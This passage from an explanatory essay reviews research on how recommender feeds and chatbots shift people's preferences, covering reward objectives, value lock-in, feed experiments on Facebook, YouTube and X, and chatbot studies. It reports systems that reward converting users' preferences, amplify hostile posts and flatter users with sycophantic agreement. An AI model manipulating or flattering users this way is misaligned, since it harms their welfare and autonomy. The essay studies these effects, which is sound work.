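Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, and converted Bob always wants to see it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous" because no way of acting is best by both sets of scores. To choose how to act, the designers have to decide whose scores count. The paper compares eight possible objectives.

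| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Rewards converting Bob even within one step |
| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving the baseline, and can still reward unwanted influence |
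| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, provided the system doesn't alter their natural course | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, counting only the next step | Can reward clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which set is correct |
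| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Doing nothing earns 100 points of real-time reward over ten steps. Converting Bob loses 100 points at the first step and earns 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Final reward uses converted Bob's preferences to score the first step too, so the total is 1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time objective, and that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies can resemble the final reward objective.

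If Bob starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone under five of the other objectives, and also under the privileged one if the designers side with natural Bob. That seems good for Bob, but less so for the person in another example from Carroll and colleagues. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The scores are exactly the same as Bob's, so under the five objectives that protect Bob, the trainer doesn't nudge Diana.

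Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but to nudge Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no single formula can produce both results. A critic might reply that the model leaves out the relevant facts, such as Diana's wish to be fitter. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't express meta-preferences directly, but they doubt that designers could ever collect everything that matters, especially for a social media feed that might influence someone's hobbies, holidays and politics at once.

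Some objectives also fail to prevent the influence they seem to rule out. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry even after he comes to hate it. Likewise, a system that considers only the next step will show people clickbait if they like it at first, even though they later lose trust in the recommendations.

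The eighth objective is the most promising for a regulator, because it allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. A tutor can meet it, for example, if the pupil wants to learn maths both before and after the lessons. But a person's possible selves often disagree, and then the system may have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking in such cases whether anyone should build the system at all. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

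### The danger of staying the same

A system that is cautious about changing people's preferences can cause preference lock-in, where it holds people to their old preferences and blocks changes that would be good for them. With the initial-reward objective, this can happen to Bob if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. The system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it converts him again. Retraining the system later may not help, because by then Bob will say he likes things as they are.

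*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) uses a mathematical model to study lock-in. In the model, each person has an assistant that keeps a record of their values and pulls them towards those recorded values. As circumstances change, people gradually learn which values suit the new ones. For example, someone who retires may need to stop caring about promotion, but an assistant whose record describes an ambitious manager keeps suggesting ways to get ahead.

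For one person in steadily changing circumstances, the model gives this result:

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

The lag is how far the person's values trail behind the ones that suit their circumstances. v is the speed at which circumstances change, w is how strongly the person learns from those circumstances, α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates that record.

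With the paper's default values for v and w, 0.002 and 0.05, a person without an assistant lags by 0.04. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1 doubles this to 0.08. If α rises to 0.5, the lag reaches 0.24, six times the lag without an assistant. Faster updating reduces the lag, because a more recent record pulls the person back less.

People may not notice the problem, because the gap between their values and the assistant's record of those values is v/λ, or 0.02 here, however strong the pull is. The assistant still seems to understand them, so they keep using it, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, people with a weak pull recovered quickly, while people with a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. If institutions also follow public opinion, the lag slows change in society as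 a whole.

The model assumes that assistants pull people towards the past, so it can't show that real assistants do. It also assumes that each situation has a best set of values. If society became crueller, Viktor's new taste might count as successful adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social pressure can be a moral necessity, but their measure of success doesn't account for this.

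The same assumption complicates their remedy, "adaptive alignment", in which an assistant reduces its influence and updates its record faster when someone's values lag behind their circumstances. The assistant would have to know which values suit those circumstances, which requires something like an objective account of welfare. A simpler safeguard would be to let people revise their recorded goals and remind them periodically to do so.

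### What a regulator can use now

A regulator can put a system in a stricter risk tier without choosing one of the seven standards or deciding that every shift the system causes is a harm. The stricter tier requires the system's maker to monitor the shifts, explain them or give users more control. Justifying these requirements takes less certainty than justifying a ban, and Carroll and colleagues argue that precautions against manipulation shouldn't wait for an agreed definition.

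The regulator can start with cases where several standards agree. Viktor's change is a harm under five of the seven, and the manipulation standard is inconclusive. Only his later approval clearly favours the feed, and the feed produced that approval. If an investigation found many users like Viktor, the regulator could act without deciding whether the earlier self, meta-preferences or objective welfare matters most.

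Cases like Jonas's call for a lighter approach. His app could tell him that it plans to introduce unfamiliar music, let him refuse and let him reset his recommendations. These measures respect his meta-preferences and make hidden influence harder, without requiring anyone to decide whether jazz is better than pop. They also allow growth, which a rule against all departures from the baseline would prevent.

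Mira's case is harder, and it would help to ask her what she wants at different times. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. A companion app could ask new users how often they want to see their friends, and ask again after six months. If Mira's answer drops from twice a week to never, she may have outgrown those friends, so the drop alone doesn't prove harm. But if many more users than comparable non-users give up their friends, and many of those users said at the start that they didn't want to, the regulator has a good reason to investigate.

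Asking people whether an app has changed them can itself prompt them to say yes. New users may not foresee what they will care about later, so they should be able to revise their first answers. The company should not be the only one asking, because it earns money from the evenings Mira spends at home.

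## What experiments on recommender feeds have found

Experiments with real users can test whether feeds change people's tastes outside simulations. Researchers usually give a randomly chosen group of users a different feed, wait for days or months, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference in their answers must come from the feeds.

Most of these experiments have studied politics in the United States. They typically asked how warmly people felt towards the other party, which is an attitude, or whether they thought a claim was true, which is a belief. Clicks and viewing time measure only behaviour. Few of the experiments asked people to rank options or say what they wanted to see, although such questions come closest to measuring preferences.

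### Leaving a genre on Amazon

The evidence on ordinary tastes includes studies that simply observed people over many years. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked at whether Amazon's customers had found it harder over time to stop being treated as fans of a kind of book. The data were about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Rystrøm used a measure called "barrier to exit", which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed in 2019 and which takes four steps:

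1. For each period, add up a reader's ratings in a category such as thrillers, giving more weight to books that fit the category well.
2. Work out the reader's usual range, which is the average of recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations.
3. Find each stretch in which the score starts above this range and ends below it.
4. Add up the scores in between. The total is the barrier to exit.

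Suppose a reader's usual range for thrillers is 2 to 10. If the reader's scores over five periods are 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1, the barrier is 8 + 6 + 5 = 19. If the scores go from 11 to 6 to 1, the barrier is only 6.

Among about 51,000 readers who left a category in this sense, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years, after accounting for how many books they rated. One explanation is that Amazon's recommender got better at keeping people in their old tastes, but Rystrøm accepts that this is no "smoking gun". Amazon probably learns more from what people buy and browse than from their ratings, the early years have little data, and only very active users rated enough books for the calculation.

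The study also has no comparison group. Amazon's catalogue and customers changed a great deal in those 20 years, and either change could have raised the barrier. The measure leaves out everyone who never left a genre, so it can't show whether the recommender kept those readers there or they simply continued to like the genre.

Rystrøm also describes a 2014 study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. Nguyen and colleagues found that users saw a slightly narrower range of films over time. But the range narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the recommender were causing the narrowing. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people who follow recommendations may be more adventurous to begin with.

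### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Random assignment avoids that problem. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on one with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, some of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group.

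The researchers measured eight attitudes and beliefs, including how extreme people's views were, how they felt about each party and whether they believed false claims. None changed measurably. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

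Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, made a bigger change. Again for three months, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, while Facebook users saw less abuse. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises a third experiment, which removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also found no significant effect on polarisation.

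These results are good evidence against the idea that changing a Facebook feed for a few months transforms people's politics. There are several reasons not to take them much further:

- Politics was a small part of the feed. For the median user, political content made up 6.9% of what they saw and news 6.7%.
- Participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm continued to influence which posts reached participants through them.
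- People's political views may be unusually hard to move in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

Meta's involvement is another concern, although the company could not block publication and the academics had the final say on the analysis. Michael Wagner, the independent academic who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

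### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* without a platform's help. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched for an average of 23 minutes.

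In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. Some participants got a slanted recommender, with three suggestions on the same side as the last video and one on the other. The rest got two from each side.

The slanted recommender changed what people watched but barely changed what they thought about the policies. Liberals who got it chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Liu and colleagues scored policy attitudes from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from a single experiment, in which the slanted recommender made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started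 with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

The first video mattered more than the recommender. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted suggestions ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The method can therefore detect small changes in attitude, which makes the lack of an effect from the recommender more convincing.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a recommender leads people to ever more extreme material. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Which sequence they watched made no detectable difference to their attitudes. Liu and colleagues also checked real YouTube recommendations and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

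However, they collected these recommendations without any viewing history, so they could not observe a feed that had adapted to one person's weaknesses over months. Viktor's feed took him from pranks to beatings by adapting to his reactions, and an experiment with five videos and no history can't reproduce that. Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group.

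### A week with more or less hostility

The Facebook experiments changed whose posts people saw or the order in which they saw them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted a particular kind of post. Carroll and colleagues (2023) pointed out that companies rarely let outsiders test a live recommender, since the results might damage their reputation. Piccardi and colleagues got around this with a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) as they loaded.

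The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 US users who saw at least some political content. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic attitude, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others over the course of a week.

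Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. According to Northeastern University, the version that *Science* published in 2025 also reports a change of about two degrees in each direction. The changes are small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by the same amount.

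The feed also affected people's moods while they were using it. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry and less sad, and people who saw more reported feeling angrier and sadder. When the researchers asked about emotions again at the end of the experiment, they found no significant difference between the groups. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

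A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Changing the political slant of what people see often does little, while changing the amount of hostility has a measurable effect. That explanation fits the results so far. However, the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. We also can't estimate the effect over a year by multiplying the weekly change by 52. Two degrees a week would take people past the end of the 100-degree scale, so the effect must level off or fade at some point.

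### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that also turned the algorithm on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers asked 4,965 active US users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned them to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

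The table shows the effects of switching in standard deviations. In the rows about political issues, positive numbers mean more conservative views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
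| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effects. Issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, made up about 38% of the policy issues that people on the chronological feed put first, compared with about 43% for people who switched to the algorithm. Since participants ranked the issues themselves, this is closer to a preference shift than anything in the Facebook results, but it could still partly reflect new beliefs, such as about how much crime there is.

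The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organisations. It also affected whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed.

#### Did switching it off undo the effect?

When the experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it, their views did not move back. This group was about three times as large as the one that started on the chronological feed, so a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations would almost certainly have been visible. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

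In the habit equation, slow fading doesn't produce this difference. Someone who leaves the algorithm misses the seven weeks of pushes that someone who joins it receives. Any older shift fades at the same rate either way, so the two effects should be equal and opposite, even if the person leaving has used the algorithm for years.

The equation must be leaving something out, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that it is the accounts people follow. Someone who follows an activist because of the algorithm will still see that activist's posts in a chronological feed, so switching off the algorithm doesn't stop the pushes. They tested this by checking what people's chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed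 on the chronological feed.

Saturation could produce the same pattern. If the algorithm has already shifted long-term users nearly as far as it can, seven more weeks of it would have very little effect. Removing it for those weeks would also have little effect if the shift fades slowly.

The two groups might also be different kinds of people. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it and were slightly older and more educated. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but this doesn't rule out differences in personality. Someone who dislikes being steered might choose the chronological feed and also react differently to the algorithm.

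Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation about followed accounts, because people who leave also stop seeing those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In the 2020 election, a six-week deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result didn't reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

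### What people say they want to see

A feed might show people things they don't want, even if it doesn't change what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). At the time, Twitter ranked tweets largely by how likely a user was to reply, share or linger. The researchers collected the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

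On average, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also picked tweets that were angrier and more hostile towards the other side, and people said these made them feel worse about their opponents.

This experiment measured preferences directly, but only once, so it can't show whether Twitter had changed them. It does show that people's clicks can be a poor guide to what they say they want. A platform that trained its feed on engagement could therefore push people in a direction they would not choose.

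Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as the algorithm's version. Ranking tweets by what people say they want would not necessarily show them more opposing views, because some people don't want to see those views. However, the test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and people might welcome polite tweets from the other side if more were available.

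### How much a null result excludes

The Facebook and X results may not contradict each other. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on Facebook, but their data could still fit an effect slightly smaller than the overall effect of 0.12 in the X experiment. The interventions also differed, since Facebook users lost about a third of their like-minded content while X users switched to a different feed.

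A null result also limits how large an effect could build up over a longer time, but the limit depends on how fast the effect fades. The table applies the habit equation to the Facebook experiment. It shows the largest daily push that would keep the shift within 0.12 standard deviations after 90 days, and how far that push would move someone in five years.

| Share that fades each day | Largest daily push | Shift after five years |
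|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.0013 | 2.2 |

If political attitudes fade as fast as phone habits, by about 2% a day, the Facebook result means even years of extra like-minded posts would have only a small effect. If they fade by 0.1% a day or less, a person's attitudes could shift by more than a standard deviation in five years from an effect too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment doesn't show which rate is right, because its surveys ended while the altered feeds were still running.

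The figures in the last column are upper limits, not estimates, and a daily push of zero fits the Facebook data just as well. The claim that feeds slowly transform people's politics requires an effect that is too small to detect in three months and that hardly fades. Such an effect is possible, but the null result makes the claim harder to defend.

The YouTube experiments lasted minutes rather than months, so they put a much looser limit on how large slow changes could be. None of them could reliably detect an effect of 0.01 per session, but if such effects didn't fade, 100 sessions would move someone from one end of the scale to the other. That won't happen in practice, but it shows why an experiment can give convincing evidence about sudden conversion and little evidence about accumulation.

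#### Users who have already changed

Most people in these experiments had used the platforms for years. If Facebook had already made them more partisan, random assignment would have spread those partisans evenly between the two groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the earlier change. The experiment measures only the effect of another three months on the usual feed.

This would matter little if the habit equation were exactly right, because any three months would have the same effect. But if people approach a ceiling, or keep following the accounts that first influenced them, the effect could be large for new users and close to zero for long-time users. A null result among long-time users would then be consistent with both a harmless feed and one that had already changed them years ago. The X experiment suggests this is a real possibility, since it found an effect only in the group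 that had not been using the algorithm.

People who are still unaffected by recommender feeds are hard to find. Even someone who has always used a chronological feed reads posts written to rank well in algorithmic feeds, and talks to friends who have used those feeds for years.

### Do people select what they like, or learn to like it?

Sceptics think that this search for hidden effects misses a simpler explanation, which is that people mostly watch and read what they already like. A feed full of angry politics would then mainly be a sign that the user enjoys angry politics. Several findings support them:

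- **Choice.** In the YouTube experiments, people picked videos on their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict, whichever recommender they had.
- **Subscriptions and links.** Liu and colleagues cite work by Chen and others showing that viewers of extremist YouTube channels tend to subscribe to them already. In a study by Hosseinmardi and others, people often reached political videos through links on other websites, not through recommendations.
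- **Forgetting.** Hosseinmardi and others also built bots that copied the viewing histories of real users. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too.
- **Compensation.** When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts on Facebook, people became more likely to react to the ones that remained.
- **Stated wishes.** When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed contained less from the other side.

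Together these make a strong case, because they explain why large changes to a feed often have little effect on attitudes without assuming an influence that is always just too small to measure. If people bring their tastes to the feed, regulators who restricted it would mostly frustrate them, and those who wanted extreme material would look for it elsewhere.

But most of this evidence describes what people choose today, and an earlier feed may have influenced those choices. In the X experiment, some people chose to follow conservative activists only because the researchers had randomly put them on the algorithmic feed. A researcher who looked at their accounts a year later would count those choices as selection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in the work on extremist channels, because a recommendation may have introduced viewers to a channel before they subscribed.

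A feed can also influence people through what they select. The feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues described starts with people clicking on what they already like, so evidence that they do this doesn't count against the loop. The disagreement is about the last step, whether seeing more of something makes people want it more.

The X experiment gives some support to both sides. The algorithm showed everyone more conservative posts, but attitudes seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference. If the pattern is real, the feed influenced people, but mainly those already open to the message.

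None of the experiments on real platforms could measure what happens when a feed changes what people post. Liu and colleagues kept the supply of videos fixed, and the Facebook experiments had too few users to change what everyone else wrote. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing the full feedback loop. It combines a mathematical model with experiments on hundreds of people, in which one person's clicks could affect what the next person saw. Rankings that rewarded engagement and personalisation made extremism and polarisation worse, though the experimental community was far smaller than a platform with millions of users.

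It is also unclear how far results about politics apply to other tastes. Party loyalty is among the hardest things to change, and in the X experiment it stayed the same while people's views on particular issues moved. Liu and colleagues expect opinions on less prominent topics to be easier to shift. Someone like Jonas, who has never thought much about jazz, or a man who has never placed a bet, has no similar loyalty and may be easier to influence than a voter in an election year.

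## What experiments on chatbots have found

A feed can only choose among videos that someone has already made, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person. If a user explains why a suggestion annoyed her, the chatbot can reword it to meet her objection. Li and colleagues point to other differences. People tell a chatbot about their fears and plans, which a feed has to guess from clicks. Some chatbots remember these details later, and a general assistant can connect what someone says about their marriage with what they ask about their job. Li and colleagues hypothesize that all this will strengthen the feedback between what a system learns about a user and how it influences that user, but they don't present this as a measured effect.

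*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for larger long-term risks partly on people's tendency to treat chatbots as human. People also ask chatbots for advice, and it is harder to call influence manipulative when someone has requested it. But a person who asks how to handle a quarrel has not asked to become more eager to confide in a chatbot. Most experiments so far have studied whether people would rather take their troubles to an AI or to another person.

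### Five minutes with a person or a machine

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with the same design, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. Participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their preference. The AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

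Afterwards, participants chose a partner for the next time they had something emotional to share. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect was significant both among people who had wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

The paper's counts suggest that talking to a kind stranger changed more people's minds about wanting an AI listener than talking to an AI did. Among those who talked to a human, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to an AI, about 68% had wanted one beforehand, and that share hardly rose. These comparisons are rough because the before and after questions had slightly different wording. The strangers may have changed more minds because people had expected them to be judgemental. On a seven-point scale, people rated human listeners 1.2 points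 less judgemental after the chat than before it.

Participants rated the AI above the human on empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for an AI. Yet a language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not participants had asked for one. The human in these experiments was always a stranger, so we can infer little from the results about how an AI would compare with a close friend.

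### A month of ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would talk to about personal issues. They could choose both an AI and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

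| Conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that preferences shifted "only when conversations turned personal" is a little too strong. People who chose their own topics also moved towards AI, significantly more than the non-personal group, although only about 10% of their conversations were mainly emotional support. Their preference for humans did not fall significantly more than the non-personal group's, whereas the personal group's did. The own-choice group matters most for judging everyday products because it came closest to ordinary use.

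Every group used a chatbot, so the trial compares topics and can't show how a month without ChatGPT would have affected people. Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal group but only 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI, a surprisingly large gap for randomly assigned groups of this size. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, and those who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but this may not correct for everything that made some people stay.

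*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) had already reported on the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Its updated version found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes it reported, which included loneliness and socialising. People who voluntarily used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. The two papers are compatible because a person can become more willing to confide in a chatbot within a month without becoming lonelier.

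### Learning that a chatbot is good, or coming to want it

Someone who switches to a chatbot may have discovered that it is better than they thought. Their belief has then changed, as Ana's did when she learned that the whale documentary was new, but the chatbot need not have changed what they want.

Suppose Leila cares about two things in a listener, emotional support and freedom from judgement. She rates humans 6 for support and 4 for freedom from judgement, and AI 4 for support and 6 for freedom from judgement. Her score for each listener is the average of its two ratings, weighted by how much she cares about each quality. The table shows two ways she could come to prefer the AI.

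| | Weight on support | AI's rating for support | Human's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| After learning | 70% | 6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| After a change in what she wants | 30% | 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Leila chooses the AI in both cases, so researchers can't tell from her choice alone which change took place. They also need her ratings and her weights.

Learning probably explains much of what happened in the five-minute experiments. People who chatted with an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Those who had originally wanted a human raised it to the level where people who wanted an AI had started. Shi and colleagues asked people how much each quality mattered to them only before the chat, so they could not check whether that had changed too.

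Learning could also explain the results of the month-long trial. People who discussed only non-personal topics had little chance to find out how ChatGPT handles personal problems, so we would expect no change in this group even if learning were the only cause. The declining preference for humans looks more like a change in what people want, because participants were free to choose both, but people who have found one good listener may feel less need for another.

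People can also learn things that are wrong. A user may conclude that a chatbot gives excellent advice because it keeps agreeing with them. This would be a change in belief, rather than a discovery about the quality of the advice.

Following people for longer is one way to separate these possibilities. Learning should slow down once they know the product well. If they want it more and more while their opinion of it gets worse, learning that it is good can't explain the increase.

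### Wanting more, liking less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers directly adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions that differed in warmth. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though it wanted a relationship.

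In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

The researchers measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm ones. Learning that the chatbot was good doesn't easily explain the rise, because people found the warm versions less engaging as they got to know them. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and sadness when a conversation ends is only an indirect sign of wanting more.

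Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own answers changed, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure isn't very informative on its own, because about a quarter of people would be in that group if liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. Among people who also had emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11.

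Another question, about interest in seeking AI companionship in future, came closer to measuring a preference. At the end of the month, interest was 5.8 points out of 100 higher among people who had used the warm versions, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Emotional conversations raised it by 7.5 points compared with conversations about British policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and a month later neither effect was significant. Repetition therefore seems to matter, as it would if influence accumulates. But the researchers did not assign people randomly between the two studies, and one short conversation may be too little to learn from.

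Attachment and interest in future companionship were highest with a moderately warm version, while the warmest put people off. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, these effects peaked at 0.5. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so ordinary products may already be fairly close to the level where the effects are strongest. Companies that train on ratings of single conversations will also overestimate how much people keep liking a warm chatbot over time.

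The growing attachment brought no measurable benefit. After a month, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional or social health. Emotional health was very slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) in people who had emotional conversations than in those who discussed policy. Comparing these two groups with people who had only one conversation suggests that the gap arose because discussing policy did some good, not because discussing emotions did harm.

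### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot can also appeal to people by agreeing with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm.

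People normally prefer to ask friends and family for advice. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

This result is weaker evidence of a changed preference than it looks. Each week, the researchers asked people about the specific chatbot they were using. People with a sycophantic chatbot and people with a neutral one were therefore comparing their friends with two different products, and may have found one of the products nicer. The difference appeared early, which fits this explanation. If small influences had been slowly adding up, we would expect the gap to keep widening.

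Another result is harder to explain this way because it concerns the people in participants' lives. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by other people, which seemed to account for much of their lower satisfaction. People who feel instantly understood by a chatbot may start to expect the same from friends.

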